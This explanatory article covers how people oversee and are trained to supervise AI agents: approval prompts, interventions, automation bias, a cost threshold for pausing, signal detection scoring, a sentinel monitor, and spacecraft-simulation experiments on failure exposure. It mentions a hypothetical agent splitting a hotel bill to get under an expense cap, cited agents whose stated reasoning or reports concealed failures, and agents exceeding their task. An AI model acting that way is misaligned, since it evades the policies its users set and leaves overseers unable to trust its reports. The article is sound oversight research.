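# Training people to oversee AI agents: practice environments and the judgement to intervene

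## What does overseeing an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, sending messages or paying refunds. The overseer is the person responsible for watching an agent's work and stepping in when needed. An intervention is anything the overseer does to change the course of a run, from asking a question to stopping the agent entirely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can test in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to judge its conduct while it works.

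Overseers can prepare in two ways. They can read or hear about how agents behave and where they go wrong, through a manual, a warning or a course. Or they can practise by supervising an agent that fails in a simulated or hands-on setting, deciding what to do, and finding out whether they decided well. Training in which people experience a system's failures themselves is called failure exposure. Which kind of preparation builds better judgement depends partly on what an overseer has to judge.

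### One run, step by step

An AI agent runs in a fairly simple loop, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. A program sends the user's request to a language model, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a finished answer or a request for a tool call, for example to run a command. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call. One message from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

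*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads the amount and vendor off each photo, picks an expense category and files the claim through the company's system. Then the system flags a hotel bill as above the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it pauses and asks the employee whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. She agrees, and it reads the policy and continues.

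The agent in this story asked, but another might have split the hotel bill into two claims, each under the cap, and filed both. Whether the employee would catch that depends largely on how her company arranges oversight.

### Before, during or after the action

Under the tightest form of oversight, the software holds back each consequential action until the overseer approves it. She sees the proposed step, often a single command or a form ready to send, and can allow or refuse it before any harm occurs. But she sees each step separately, so if the agent splits a hotel bill in two and the approval prompts arrive a minute apart, the halves look like two ordinary expense claims.

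Some products ask for approval of a whole plan instead, and people seem to read plans more closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The gap is weaker evidence of closer reading than it looks, because most single commands are harmless and a plan offers more to disagree with. Users can also reduce the number of prompts by writing rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approval of each action did. Even so, a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

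Watching and interrupting is a looser form of oversight. The agent keeps acting unless the overseer stops it. She follows a stream of file names, commands and commentary from the model and can interrupt at any moment. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) separates interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the person does the next steps by hand. It also notes that the software needs a sensible way to handle an action already under way, such as a half-sent payment.

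The third option is to review the finished work, perhaps with a log, and accept, correct or undo it. The overseer has time and can see the whole run, so the split hotel bill is easiest to spot at this stage, but the finance department may already have paid it. Reviewers can also take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the technology firm where the researchers work. Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. The study also found developers overseeing agents before a run began, by limiting what the agent could touch or working out the plan with it.

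People combine these arrangements. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, found that they set limits in advance, followed the run as it happened and reviewed the work afterwards. How closely they checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on Anthropic's usage data, newcomers let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. This is consistent with users moving from approving each action to watching the run, but it could also mean that the more cautious users had given up on the tool.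 Nearly all of this evidence comes from programmers, who can read what their agent is doing, which an employee using an agent to file expenses may not be able to do.

### Monitor, decide, intervene

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* partly in response to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. They describe the overseer's work as the same loop in every arrangement. The overseer monitors the system, assesses what she sees against the goals of the oversight, decides whether to act and, if so, intervenes. An intervention changes the situation, so the monitoring starts again. In their medical example, a radiologist notices a false finding from an AI tool, judges it a risk to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. The employee with the receipts follows the same steps. She notices two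 claims from one hotel for one night, works out that the split gets around the cap, decides that this matters and withdraws them. Then she looks for other receipts that the agent has treated the same way.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which cues accumulate until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. Monitoring can fail because a cue never appears on the screen, or because the overseer overlooks it or mistakes it for something harmless. Training can plausibly help with overlooked and misread cues, but not with cues the screen doesn't show.

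To intervene, an overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable action has to exist at that moment. Willingness is easy to forget. People can learn from a manual where the stop button is without becoming more willing to press it.

### From a question to a shutdown

The possible interventions, in rough order of how much they disturb the work, are these:

- Asking: the employee asks why one hotel stay became two claims.
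- Correcting: she tells the agent to file the stay as one claim, or changes a rule that it works under.
- Pausing: she halts the run, checks the policy herself and lets the agent resume.
- Taking over: she files the hotel claim by hand and gives the rest back to the agent.
- Stopping: she ends the run.
- Undoing: she withdraws the claims that the agent has already filed.
- Escalating: she reports the problem to someone who can change or suspend the agent for the whole company.

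*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks interventions by mental effort, with interrupting and resuming lowest, taking detailed control higher, and changing the data, thresholds or rules higher still. An overseer can end a run without understanding what went wrong, but needs to understand it well to make a good correction. Herrmann wants interventions to leave the system able to carry on, which rules out the emergency stop as the normal tool. Training in which people only practise stopping the agent therefore leaves out the harder skills.

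An overseer's options also depend on what the designers built. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists five provisions: a preview of the plan, confirmation of risky steps, controls for interrupting or taking over, explanations of actions, and a preference for reversible steps, such as drafts and dry runs.

### How overseers go wrong

Researchers who study automated aids have terms for these failures. The table gives each term with an example from the expense agent. Situation awareness comes last because overseers need it and tend to lose it.

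| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission error | Failing to notice a problem because the automated system raised no alarm | The agent files the same taxi receipt twice, no warning appears, and the employee misses it. |
| Commission error | Following an automated system's recommendation although it is wrong | The agent recommends claiming a private dinner as client entertainment, and she clicks yes. |
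| Automation bias | The tendency to accept what an automated system says or does in place of one's own checking | She takes the agent's total as right without looking at the receipts. |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants | After a month of clean reports she stops opening them, though the agent still misfiles one claim in twenty. |
| Approval fatigue | The loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless | The fortieth prompt would charge the wrong department, and she approves it as fast as the others. |
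| Situation awareness | An accurate grasp of what is going on and what it means | She knows which claims the agent has filed and why the hotel bill is stuck. |

Researchers can count omission and commission errors, while automation bias, complacency and fatigue are explanations for them, and all three may fit the same missed receipt. The distinction matters in practice because a tired overseer may benefit more from fewer prompts than from training.

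In a published test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This is called a planted error, a mistake deliberately put into a system's output to see whether the person catches it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no project of their own at stake, so the figures may make its case look stronger than it is. The decline does look like approval fatigue, but more than four in five testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue cannot be the main explanation for the approvals.

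### Why an agent is harder to check than an answer

Someone checking a single AI output can usually compare it with the evidence. For example, a radiologist given an AI tool's estimate of the probability of a brain haemorrhage can look at the same scan. An agent's output is a series of actions, and a small early mistake can affect all the later ones. A misread amount can end up in a claim, then a payment, then the accounts. Mitchell and colleagues describe overseers facing dense reasoning text, tool choices and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can properly read them. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the job finished.

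Speed also weakens the remedies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people will struggle to monitor agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several interact, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail. Some actions, such as sending an email to a client, can't be undone. The overseer must decide whether to allow them beforehand, on partial evidence, and accept that she will sometimes delay an action that was fine.

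An agent may also explain its actions, for example by adding a sentence about matching the policy's categories when it splits a hotel bill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and other work in which agents' reports concealed failures. They also cite studies in which people took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. So an overseer who has read the agent's justification for the hotel bill still has to check the split against the receipt.

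Agents can take over some of this work by asking the user questions. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks. These check-ins help when the agent treats a point as uncertain, but not when it makes a mistake confidently, and those are the mistakes an overseer most needs to find without the agent's help.

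### Why the question matters now

Agents have spread quickly, at least in programming. In a report on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic states that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both courses on which errors to expect and regular exercises, but do not test one against the other. They also worry that overseeing automation wears down the skills needed to oversee it, an old problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation.

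Automated checks are changing the overseer's job. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default on several Claude Code plans. The check allows routine actions and blocks risky ones, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. With such a check, an overseer makes fewer decisions, and those left to her are likely to be harder. She also gets less everyday practice, so more of her preparation has to come from training.

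## When should a person step in?

To find out whether a course improves an overseer's decisions, a trainer first needs a standard for a good decision.

### A threshold for pausing

Suppose an agent proposes an action, and the overseer can let it run or pause it and check. Pausing costs k, which covers her time and the delay. If she lets a wrong action run, it does damage L, but she can later recover a share r of that, so the final loss is L(1 − r). If p is the probability that the action is wrong, letting it run costs p × L(1 − r) on average. Pausing costs k either way. She should therefore pause when

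p > k / (L(1 − r))

Three cases with invented figures show how widely this threshold varies.

- **Deleting a storage volume.** An agent that manages a company's servers wants to delete a volume that may hold the only copy of some data. The loss would be $200,000, none of it recoverable, and a check costs $50. The threshold is 50 / 200,000 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000.
- **A refund outside policy.** A customer-service agent wants to pay a refund that the policy may not allow. The loss would be $300, the company could recover half, and a check costs $15. The threshold is 15 / 150 = 0.10.
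- **Renaming a file.** A wrong name would cause $40 worth of confusion, but renaming the file back removes 90% of that, and a check costs $5. The threshold is 5 / 4 = 1.25. No probability is above 1, so she should never pause.

Suppose p is 0.10 in all three cases. The deletion has an expected loss of $20,000, against $50 for a check. The renaming has an expected loss of 40 cents, against $5 for a check. For the refund, the expected loss and the cost of a check are both $15. Only the refund is a borderline decision, meaning one where the case for stepping in and the case for letting the action run are nearly balanced, given what the overseer can know at the time. For the deletion, she could underestimate p by a factor of 100 and still be right to check. Her decisions on the deletion and the renaming can show whether she understands the stakes, which matters, but only the refund can show how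 well she reads the evidence.

Doctors have had a rule of this kind since 1975. *The threshold model revisited* explains that Pauker and Kassirer set out to find the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. Their model puts a value on each of four outcomes (treated or untreated, ill or well). The threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating an ill one. For the overseer, the harm is k and the benefit is L(1 − r) − k, which gives the rule above.

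Guidance for software designers tends to list factors instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names reversibility, scope, confidence, cost and novelty. Most of these fit the rule. Reversibility is r, cost bears on L, and novelty or low confidence suggests a higher p. The guide also recommends approval for every irreversible action, including purchases, but the rule does not support that. If a check costs $5, an irreversible $10 purchase is worth checking only when it is more than 50% likely to be wrong.

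### What the rule leaves out

The overseer doesn't know p. Software can estimate it, but the estimates need checking. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a critic, to predict when an agent would fail. For one agent, the critic's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 36 percentage points on average, and by 15 after a standard correction.

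Reviewers also disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play three reviewers with different instructions and judge 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. This only hints at how much people would differ. Medical researchers have repeatedly tried to measure treatment thresholds, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best method.

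The overseer may also pause to check an action and still miss the error. If her check finds only half of the wrong refunds, pausing prevents half as much loss and the threshold doubles to 0.20. When p is high enough, she does better to refuse the action without checking. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes an equivalent in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold with two for cases in which the doctor can order an imperfect test. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor rules the disease out. If it is above the upper threshold, she treats without testing, and if it is between the two, she orders the test.

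The same reasoning applies to the refund. If refusing a legitimate refund costs $60 in complaints, an overseer with a perfect check should let the refund run when p is below 0.10, check it when p is between 0.10 and 0.75, and refuse it when p is higher. If her check finds only half of the wrong refunds, checking is worthwhile only when p is between 0.20 and 0.33, so she needs to know how good her checks are.

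Pausing an agent can also do harm. Vasudev and colleagues ran agents on test tasks with and without a critic that interrupted a run when it predicted failure. The critic was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, yet on one set of questions its interruptions cut an agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best. The researchers explain this using the share of failing runs that an interruption rescues (recovery) and the share of successful runs that it ruins (disruption). Interrupting helps only if the agent's failure rate is higher than disruption / (recovery + disruption). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, recovery was about 12% and disruption about 56%, so the threshold was about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test interruptions raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The critic could only undo a step or add a warning, and a person who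 gives a specific correction may disrupt less.

Each pause also uses up the reviewer's attention. Turan simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. When the system sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the simulation shows what fatigue would do but is little evidence of how quickly people tire. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for an answer itself or ask a busy person. If the penalty for asking is small, the best policy is to ask at once. At the highest penalty in the example, the agent should ask only after six failed searches.

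The overseer's k therefore rises through the day. The sixtieth refund request takes the same $15 of her time as the first, but it also leaves her less attention for the requests after it. Herrmann warns against making users permanently suspicious of AI, because the extra checking adds work and makes people and the system perform worse together.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A course can make an overseer step in more often without making her any better at telling which actions are wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and decides whether to cycle or drive to work. If it rains, driving is a hit and cycling is a miss; if it stays dry, driving is a false alarm and cycling is a correct rejection. For an overseer, a hit is pausing a wrong action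 and a false alarm is pausing a sound one.

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard model, in which the strength of the evidence varies from case to case. Here, the evidence that an action is wrong would form one bell curve for sound actions and another for wrong actions, equally wide but centred on a higher value. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two curves. It measures how well the overseer tells wrong actions from sound ones, regardless of how readily she steps in. The criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before stepping in.

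d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

criterion = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A positive criterion means she leans towards letting actions run, and a negative one means she leans towards pausing them.

The table shows an overseer before training and after each of two imaginary courses. The last two columns give the cost of 1,000 refund decisions, counting $15 for every pause and $150 for every wrong refund she lets through.

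| Overseer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion | Cost if 10% are wrong | Cost if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | $8,250 | $2,175 |
| After course A | 80% | 24% | 1.55 | −0.07 | $7,440 | $3,984 |
| After course B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | $5,550 | $1,905 |
| Never pauses | 0% | 0% | – | – | $15,000 | $1,500 |

Course A made her more suspicious but no better at telling wrong refunds from correct ones, while course B improved her judgement. Both raised the share of wrong refunds she caught from 60% to 80%, so the courses would look equal if we counted only catches. Course A still lowers the total cost if one refund in ten is wrong, but nearly doubles it if one in a hundred is.

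How suspicious she should be depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. She should pause when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong action than from a sound one by at least this ratio:

[(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of actions that are wrong before she looks at any evidence, and the cost of a miss is how much more it costs than a catch ($150 − $15 = $135 for a refund). *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* derives the part that depends on how common each kind of case is, and *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* adds the payoffs. This is the same pausing threshold as before, applied to the probability of an error after she has seen the evidence. With 10% of refunds wrong, the ratio is 9 × 15/135 = 1, so she should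 pause as soon as the evidence favours an error. With 1% wrong, the ratio is 11, so she should wait for strong evidence.

This is why never pausing is the cheapest row in the last column. All three versions of the overseer pause too readily for a 1% error rate. If each used her best criterion, the cost would fall to about $1,360 before training and $1,070 after course B, so better judgement still saves money. People who practise where errors are common may return to work with too low a criterion. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates alarms that stop a robot in the middle of a task. It makes a similar calculation and gives a break-even false-alarm rate, above which acting on the alarms is worse than never intervening. When 1% of refunds are wrong and an overseer catches 80% of those, that rate is about 7%.

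A course therefore has to report false alarms as well as catches, along with the error rate in its test. More suspicion can make oversight worse. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and finds that, when the AI is more accurate than the person, being ready to accept its advice helps more as the person gets better at spotting bad advice. The way a system presents its help can also change how much evidence people accept as sufficient. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) finds that a system that recommends an answer changes this threshold, while a hypothesis-driven system leaves it about where it is without AI. A test of overseers should therefore include whatever explanations and recommendations the real agent gives.

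Some published work already reports both numbers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used the simulated day of agent actions described in the previous section, with 11 actions that the task required and 7 that went beyond it. The 34 people who decided on every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions run. That gives a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, a d′ of about 1.81 and a criterion of about 0.66, which means they leaned towards letting actions run, though calculating from group averages gives only a rough idea of individuals. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three permission designs, although people who had written their own rules blocked less overreach, so self-reported confidence can't replace a test.

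A test with only seven wrong actions can compare groups but will often misjudge individuals. Someone who catches all seven has a hit rate of 100%, and z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and to do the same for false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this fix in a study of spotting AI teammates. Even with the fix, catching five of the seven instead of four raises d′ by about 0.33, more than half of the gain from course B.

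### Late interventions and unauthorised actions

The threshold treats each action separately, but an early mistake can cause most of its harm through later actions. Suppose the agent misreads the refund policy at its third step and then pays 40 wrong refunds. The threshold for any one refund is 0.10. Pausing at the third step would prevent a loss of 40 × $150 = $6,000, so the threshold there is 0.0025. L has to include all the losses an action leads to, which the overseer can seldom foresee.

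Evidence also tends to arrive late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by agents that work through a command line. Half had made their decisive mistake by step 7 and were beyond recovery around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. Software that monitored the runs live detected between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before it was too late. An overseer who waits until p is clearly above the threshold may pause the run too late to save it. She then has to decide which earlier actions to undo, which the rule doesn't cover.

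An agent can also exceed its task without doing any harm. In Yan's simulated day, the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't include. Of the 34 people approving each action, 30 (88%) allowed the call. They were right by the threshold, since a needless phone call does almost no harm, but by Yan's standard they missed an overreach. Twelve of the 34 let the agent read private messages, and 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

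It is debatable whether the airport call was a mistake. Many travellers would be glad of it, and the participants had no real trip at stake. But people's approvals don't settle what they authorised. Among participants who had written rules, Yan found 56 cases in which someone was asked to approve an action they had earlier said the agent should never take. They approved 24 of them. The harm from letting an agent widen its own task is also hard to include in L, because much of it lies in what the agent may do next time. It seems better to ask first whether anyone authorised the action, and to weigh the consequences only if someone did.

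### How one study labels the right decision

Trainers who want to score overseers need examples with known answers. The most detailed attempt is the paper by Zhao and colleagues, from September 2026, which trains a "sentinel", a small language model that inspects each action a coding agent proposes before it runs. The sentinel chooses between three responses:

- Allow: the action runs, because there is too little evidence that stepping in would help the agent finish the task.
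- Redirect: the sentinel holds the action back and gives advice, and the agent proposes something else by itself.
- Hard pause: the run stops until a person supplies missing information, authorisation or a preference.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, following guidelines that people had written. It assessed each possible intervention using three questions. Does the problem seriously threaten the task, or is the action merely untidy? Has the agent already noticed the problem and started to recover? What specific loss would stepping in prevent, or what obstacle would it remove? The second question adds to the threshold rule because r is higher when an agent repairs its own mistakes, so an overseer who ignores this will step in too often.

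People then reviewed 2,252 of the proposed interventions and rejected 570 (25.3%). The most common reasons were that the agent could recover from a small flaw, that it was already dealing with the problem, or that the pause came before the agent needed any outside information. Even a strong model given the guidelines recommended intervening too often. The reviewers concentrated on proposed interventions, so the audit provides much less evidence of how often the model allowed an action it should have stopped.

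In a test on 50 programming tasks, the larger sentinel raised the number solved from 15 to 22. The researchers judged 109 (45%) of its 242 interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. An older method intervened 284 times, and only three of those interventions were beneficial. Two weaker versions of the sentinel gave fewer false alarms but missed more actions that needed intervention, and the agent solved fewer tasks with them. The researchers suggest that a coding agent can sometimes recognise a low-risk false alarm and carry on, whereas a missed error goes ahead. Vasudev and colleagues found an agent that coped badly with interruptions, so trainers would have to measure how much a false alarm hinders the agent their overseers will supervise.

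The labels suit people less well than they suit the sentinel. They mark whether stepping in would help finish the task, so an unauthorised shortcut that worked could count as "allow". The labelling model was also given a record of what happened after each action, which an overseer never has when deciding. That record covered only one continuation, so the label is an informed guess about what an intervention would have changed. Replaying the same moment several times with and without the intervention would measure the effect directly. In borderline cases, a trainer who used the labels unchanged would mark an overseer wrong whenever a sensible choice turned out badly.

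## Does experiencing failures teach more than being warned about them?

A few experiments directly compare experiencing failures with being warned about them. The researchers warned all participants that an automated aid could fail, had some of them also experience a failure in training, and then made the aid fail for everyone in a test. Participants who had experienced a failure did better than those who had only been warned, but mainly on the kind of failure they had experienced.

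Most of this work comes from one laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology and dates from 2006 to 2012. The aids were rule-based programs built for a narrow task, and the experimenters decided in advance when the aids would go wrong.

### A simulated spacecraft

The Berlin experiments use a simulation called AutoCAMS. Each participant supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, whose five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within a target range. The system normally runs by itself but occasionally has a fault, such as a leaking valve or a sensor that gives false readings, and the participant has to find the cause and order the right repair.

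An automated aid helps by raising an alarm when it detects a fault and displaying a diagnosis, usually with the steps for dealing with the fault. In some versions the participant carries out those steps, and in others the aid does so once she confirms. A repair takes 60 seconds and clears the fault if the diagnosis was right. Otherwise the fault remains, and she has to keep the cabin stable by hand until she finds the real cause.

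She can also check the aid's work against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes, but each stays hidden until she clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds. In the later version of the simulation, two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. Two side tasks, recording a reading every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random, compete for her attention. Because each reading requires a click, the researchers could use the log to measure how much each person checked, instead of relying on what people said about their own vigilance.

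The aid detects and diagnoses faults, and either function can fail without the other. A missed fault can lead to an omission error, and a false diagnosis can lead to a commission error.

### Two missed alarms in training

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recruited 24 engineering students who had never used AutoCAMS. In a four-hour session on the first day, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. On the second day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

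Ten faults occurred during this training. For half of the students, the warned group, the aid detected and diagnosed all ten. For the other half, the exposed group, it raised no alarm for two. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how many they had found, so that nobody could overlook the misses.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

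| Failure in the test | Errors in the warned group | Errors in the exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Fault 10: no alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Fault 13: no alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Fault 14: false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The log shows how the exposed group caught fault 10. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid was reporting nothing wrong, the exposed students opened about 19 readings a minute and the warned students opened about 14. The exposed students had learned that the system could have a fault even when the aid didn't report one.

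The gap at fault 10 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the groups were small. The researchers excluded one student who had not followed the instructions, and the percentages are consistent only with errors by 8 of 10 warned students and 2 of 11 exposed students. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97% for warned people and from 2% to 52% for exposed people.

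By fault 13 the warned group had caught up. Bahner and colleagues attribute this to fault 10, which gave the warned students the experience the others had already had in training. If so, experiencing failures in training taught the same lesson one failure earlier, and its value depends on how much damage the first live failure does. For an agent that files taxi receipts, the first miss might cost a duplicate fare, and the overseer could reasonably learn on the job. For the agent in the earlier example that deletes a storage volume, the first miss would cost $200,000.

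The warned students may also have been alert only because the aid had failed so recently. Fault 13 came three faults after fault 10, which is too soon to show whether they would have stayed alert.

### People distrust the part that failed

Seventeen of the 23 students fell for the false diagnosis at fault 14, in nearly equal numbers from each group. By then the aid had missed two faults in the test for everyone, and two more in training for the exposed group, but these misses don't seem to have protected them. Both groups had opened about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis in the first nine faults, so exposure to missed alarms had not made students more careful about diagnoses. Careful checking did matter, though. The students who recognised the false diagnosis had been opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who fell for it.

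In a companion experiment from 2006, the aid instead gave false diagnoses in training. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, students who had met these false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. When the aid reported no fault, however, they looked at no more readings than the warned students did. This second finding, from an exploratory analysis, prompted the 2008 experiment. The summary gives no count of commission errors, so it shows that the two experiments had opposite patterns of checking, but not whether the same was true of mistakes.

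Together, the experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the function they saw fail and continue to trust the rest. Bahner and colleagues regard this as good in principle, because someone who can tell a reliable part from an unreliable one can direct her checks where they are needed. It was also fairly reasonable for the students to conclude that the diagnoses were sound, since they had seen several missed alarms and no false diagnosis. They were wrong because their training had shown them only some of the possible failures.

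This is why the paper recommends that training include failures of each function the aid performs. That is manageable for an aid with two functions, but an agent that can file claims, send emails and edit records has many more, and nobody has listed all the ways it can go wrong. It also isn't clear how broadly people would generalise from an agent's failures. Someone who has seen an agent split a hotel bill to get under a cap might become wary of every way around the expense policy, or only of hotel bills. AutoCAMS can't settle this, because its functions are plainly visible on the screen. The finding may not even hold for all simple systems, since Bahner and colleagues mention a 1996 study in which distrust did spread from one function to another.

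### One false diagnosis at the start

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether exposure to failures helps people with the kind of failure that most of the earlier students could not deal with. The participants were 88 engineering students who had first passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand. All of them were told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

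The first diagnosis of the session was false for half of the students. The aid then gave five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, over one or four half-hour blocks, and finished with a false one. The table shows how many of the 22 students in each cell accepted that last diagnosis.

| Earlier false diagnosis? | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 | 3 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
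| Yes | 0 | 2 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

This is the best evidence that a single failure can teach something that a warning doesn't, but it is still thin. The researchers' test gives a probability below 3% that chance alone would produce such a gap, but an exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 5%. The conclusion would have changed if two or three decisions had been different.

The number of correct diagnoses made no detectable difference. The researchers had expected a long run of good advice to make people careless, but among students with no earlier failure, six made the error after five correct diagnoses and three made it after twenty. These counts are too low to support a conclusion in either direction.

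Reichenbach and colleagues also asked the students in the two longer sessions how much they trusted the aid. An early false diagnosis lowered trust sharply, and it took about twenty correct diagnoses to restore it. But students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this difference lasted for all four blocks. A trainer who measured the effect with a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that it was wearing off.

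The early failure might have made people more suspicious without making them better judges, which is the problem with the imaginary course A in the previous section. Neither this paper nor the fuller journal version reports how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so nobody can calculate d′ from them. Some indirect evidence suggests that the students' judgement did improve. Those who had experienced a failure opened more readings but took no longer to decide. The readings in AutoCAMS also contradict a false diagnosis unambiguously, so someone who checks properly should catch more errors without refusing more good advice. Many decisions about agents can't be checked so conclusively. When an overseer reads the refund policy and still can't tell whether a payment is allowed, a habit of checking more is of limited help.

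### Looking without taking in

The 2010 experiment also examined why people accept a false diagnosis. As soon as a student had decided on the last one, the simulation stopped, and the researchers asked which diagnosis the aid had displayed, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. They then compared the answers with the log. The eleven errors fell into three groups:

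- Six students had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened all of them but couldn't correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened all of them, could report that they contradicted the diagnosis, and accepted it anyway. He gave no clear reason.

Of the four students who couldn't correctly report the readings, three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much lower. The flow would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been right.

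*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports this experiment and an earlier one that supports the same conclusion. In the earlier experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, which carried out different amounts of the repair, and 14 worked without an aid. The experimenters explicitly warned the aided students to check the aid's diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. On this fault, students with an aid and a warning did far worse than students with neither. Over the rest of the session, the aid raised correct diagnoses from about 91% to nearly 100%, so teaching people to ignore it would have been a poor remedy.

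Of the 18 students who accepted the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual.

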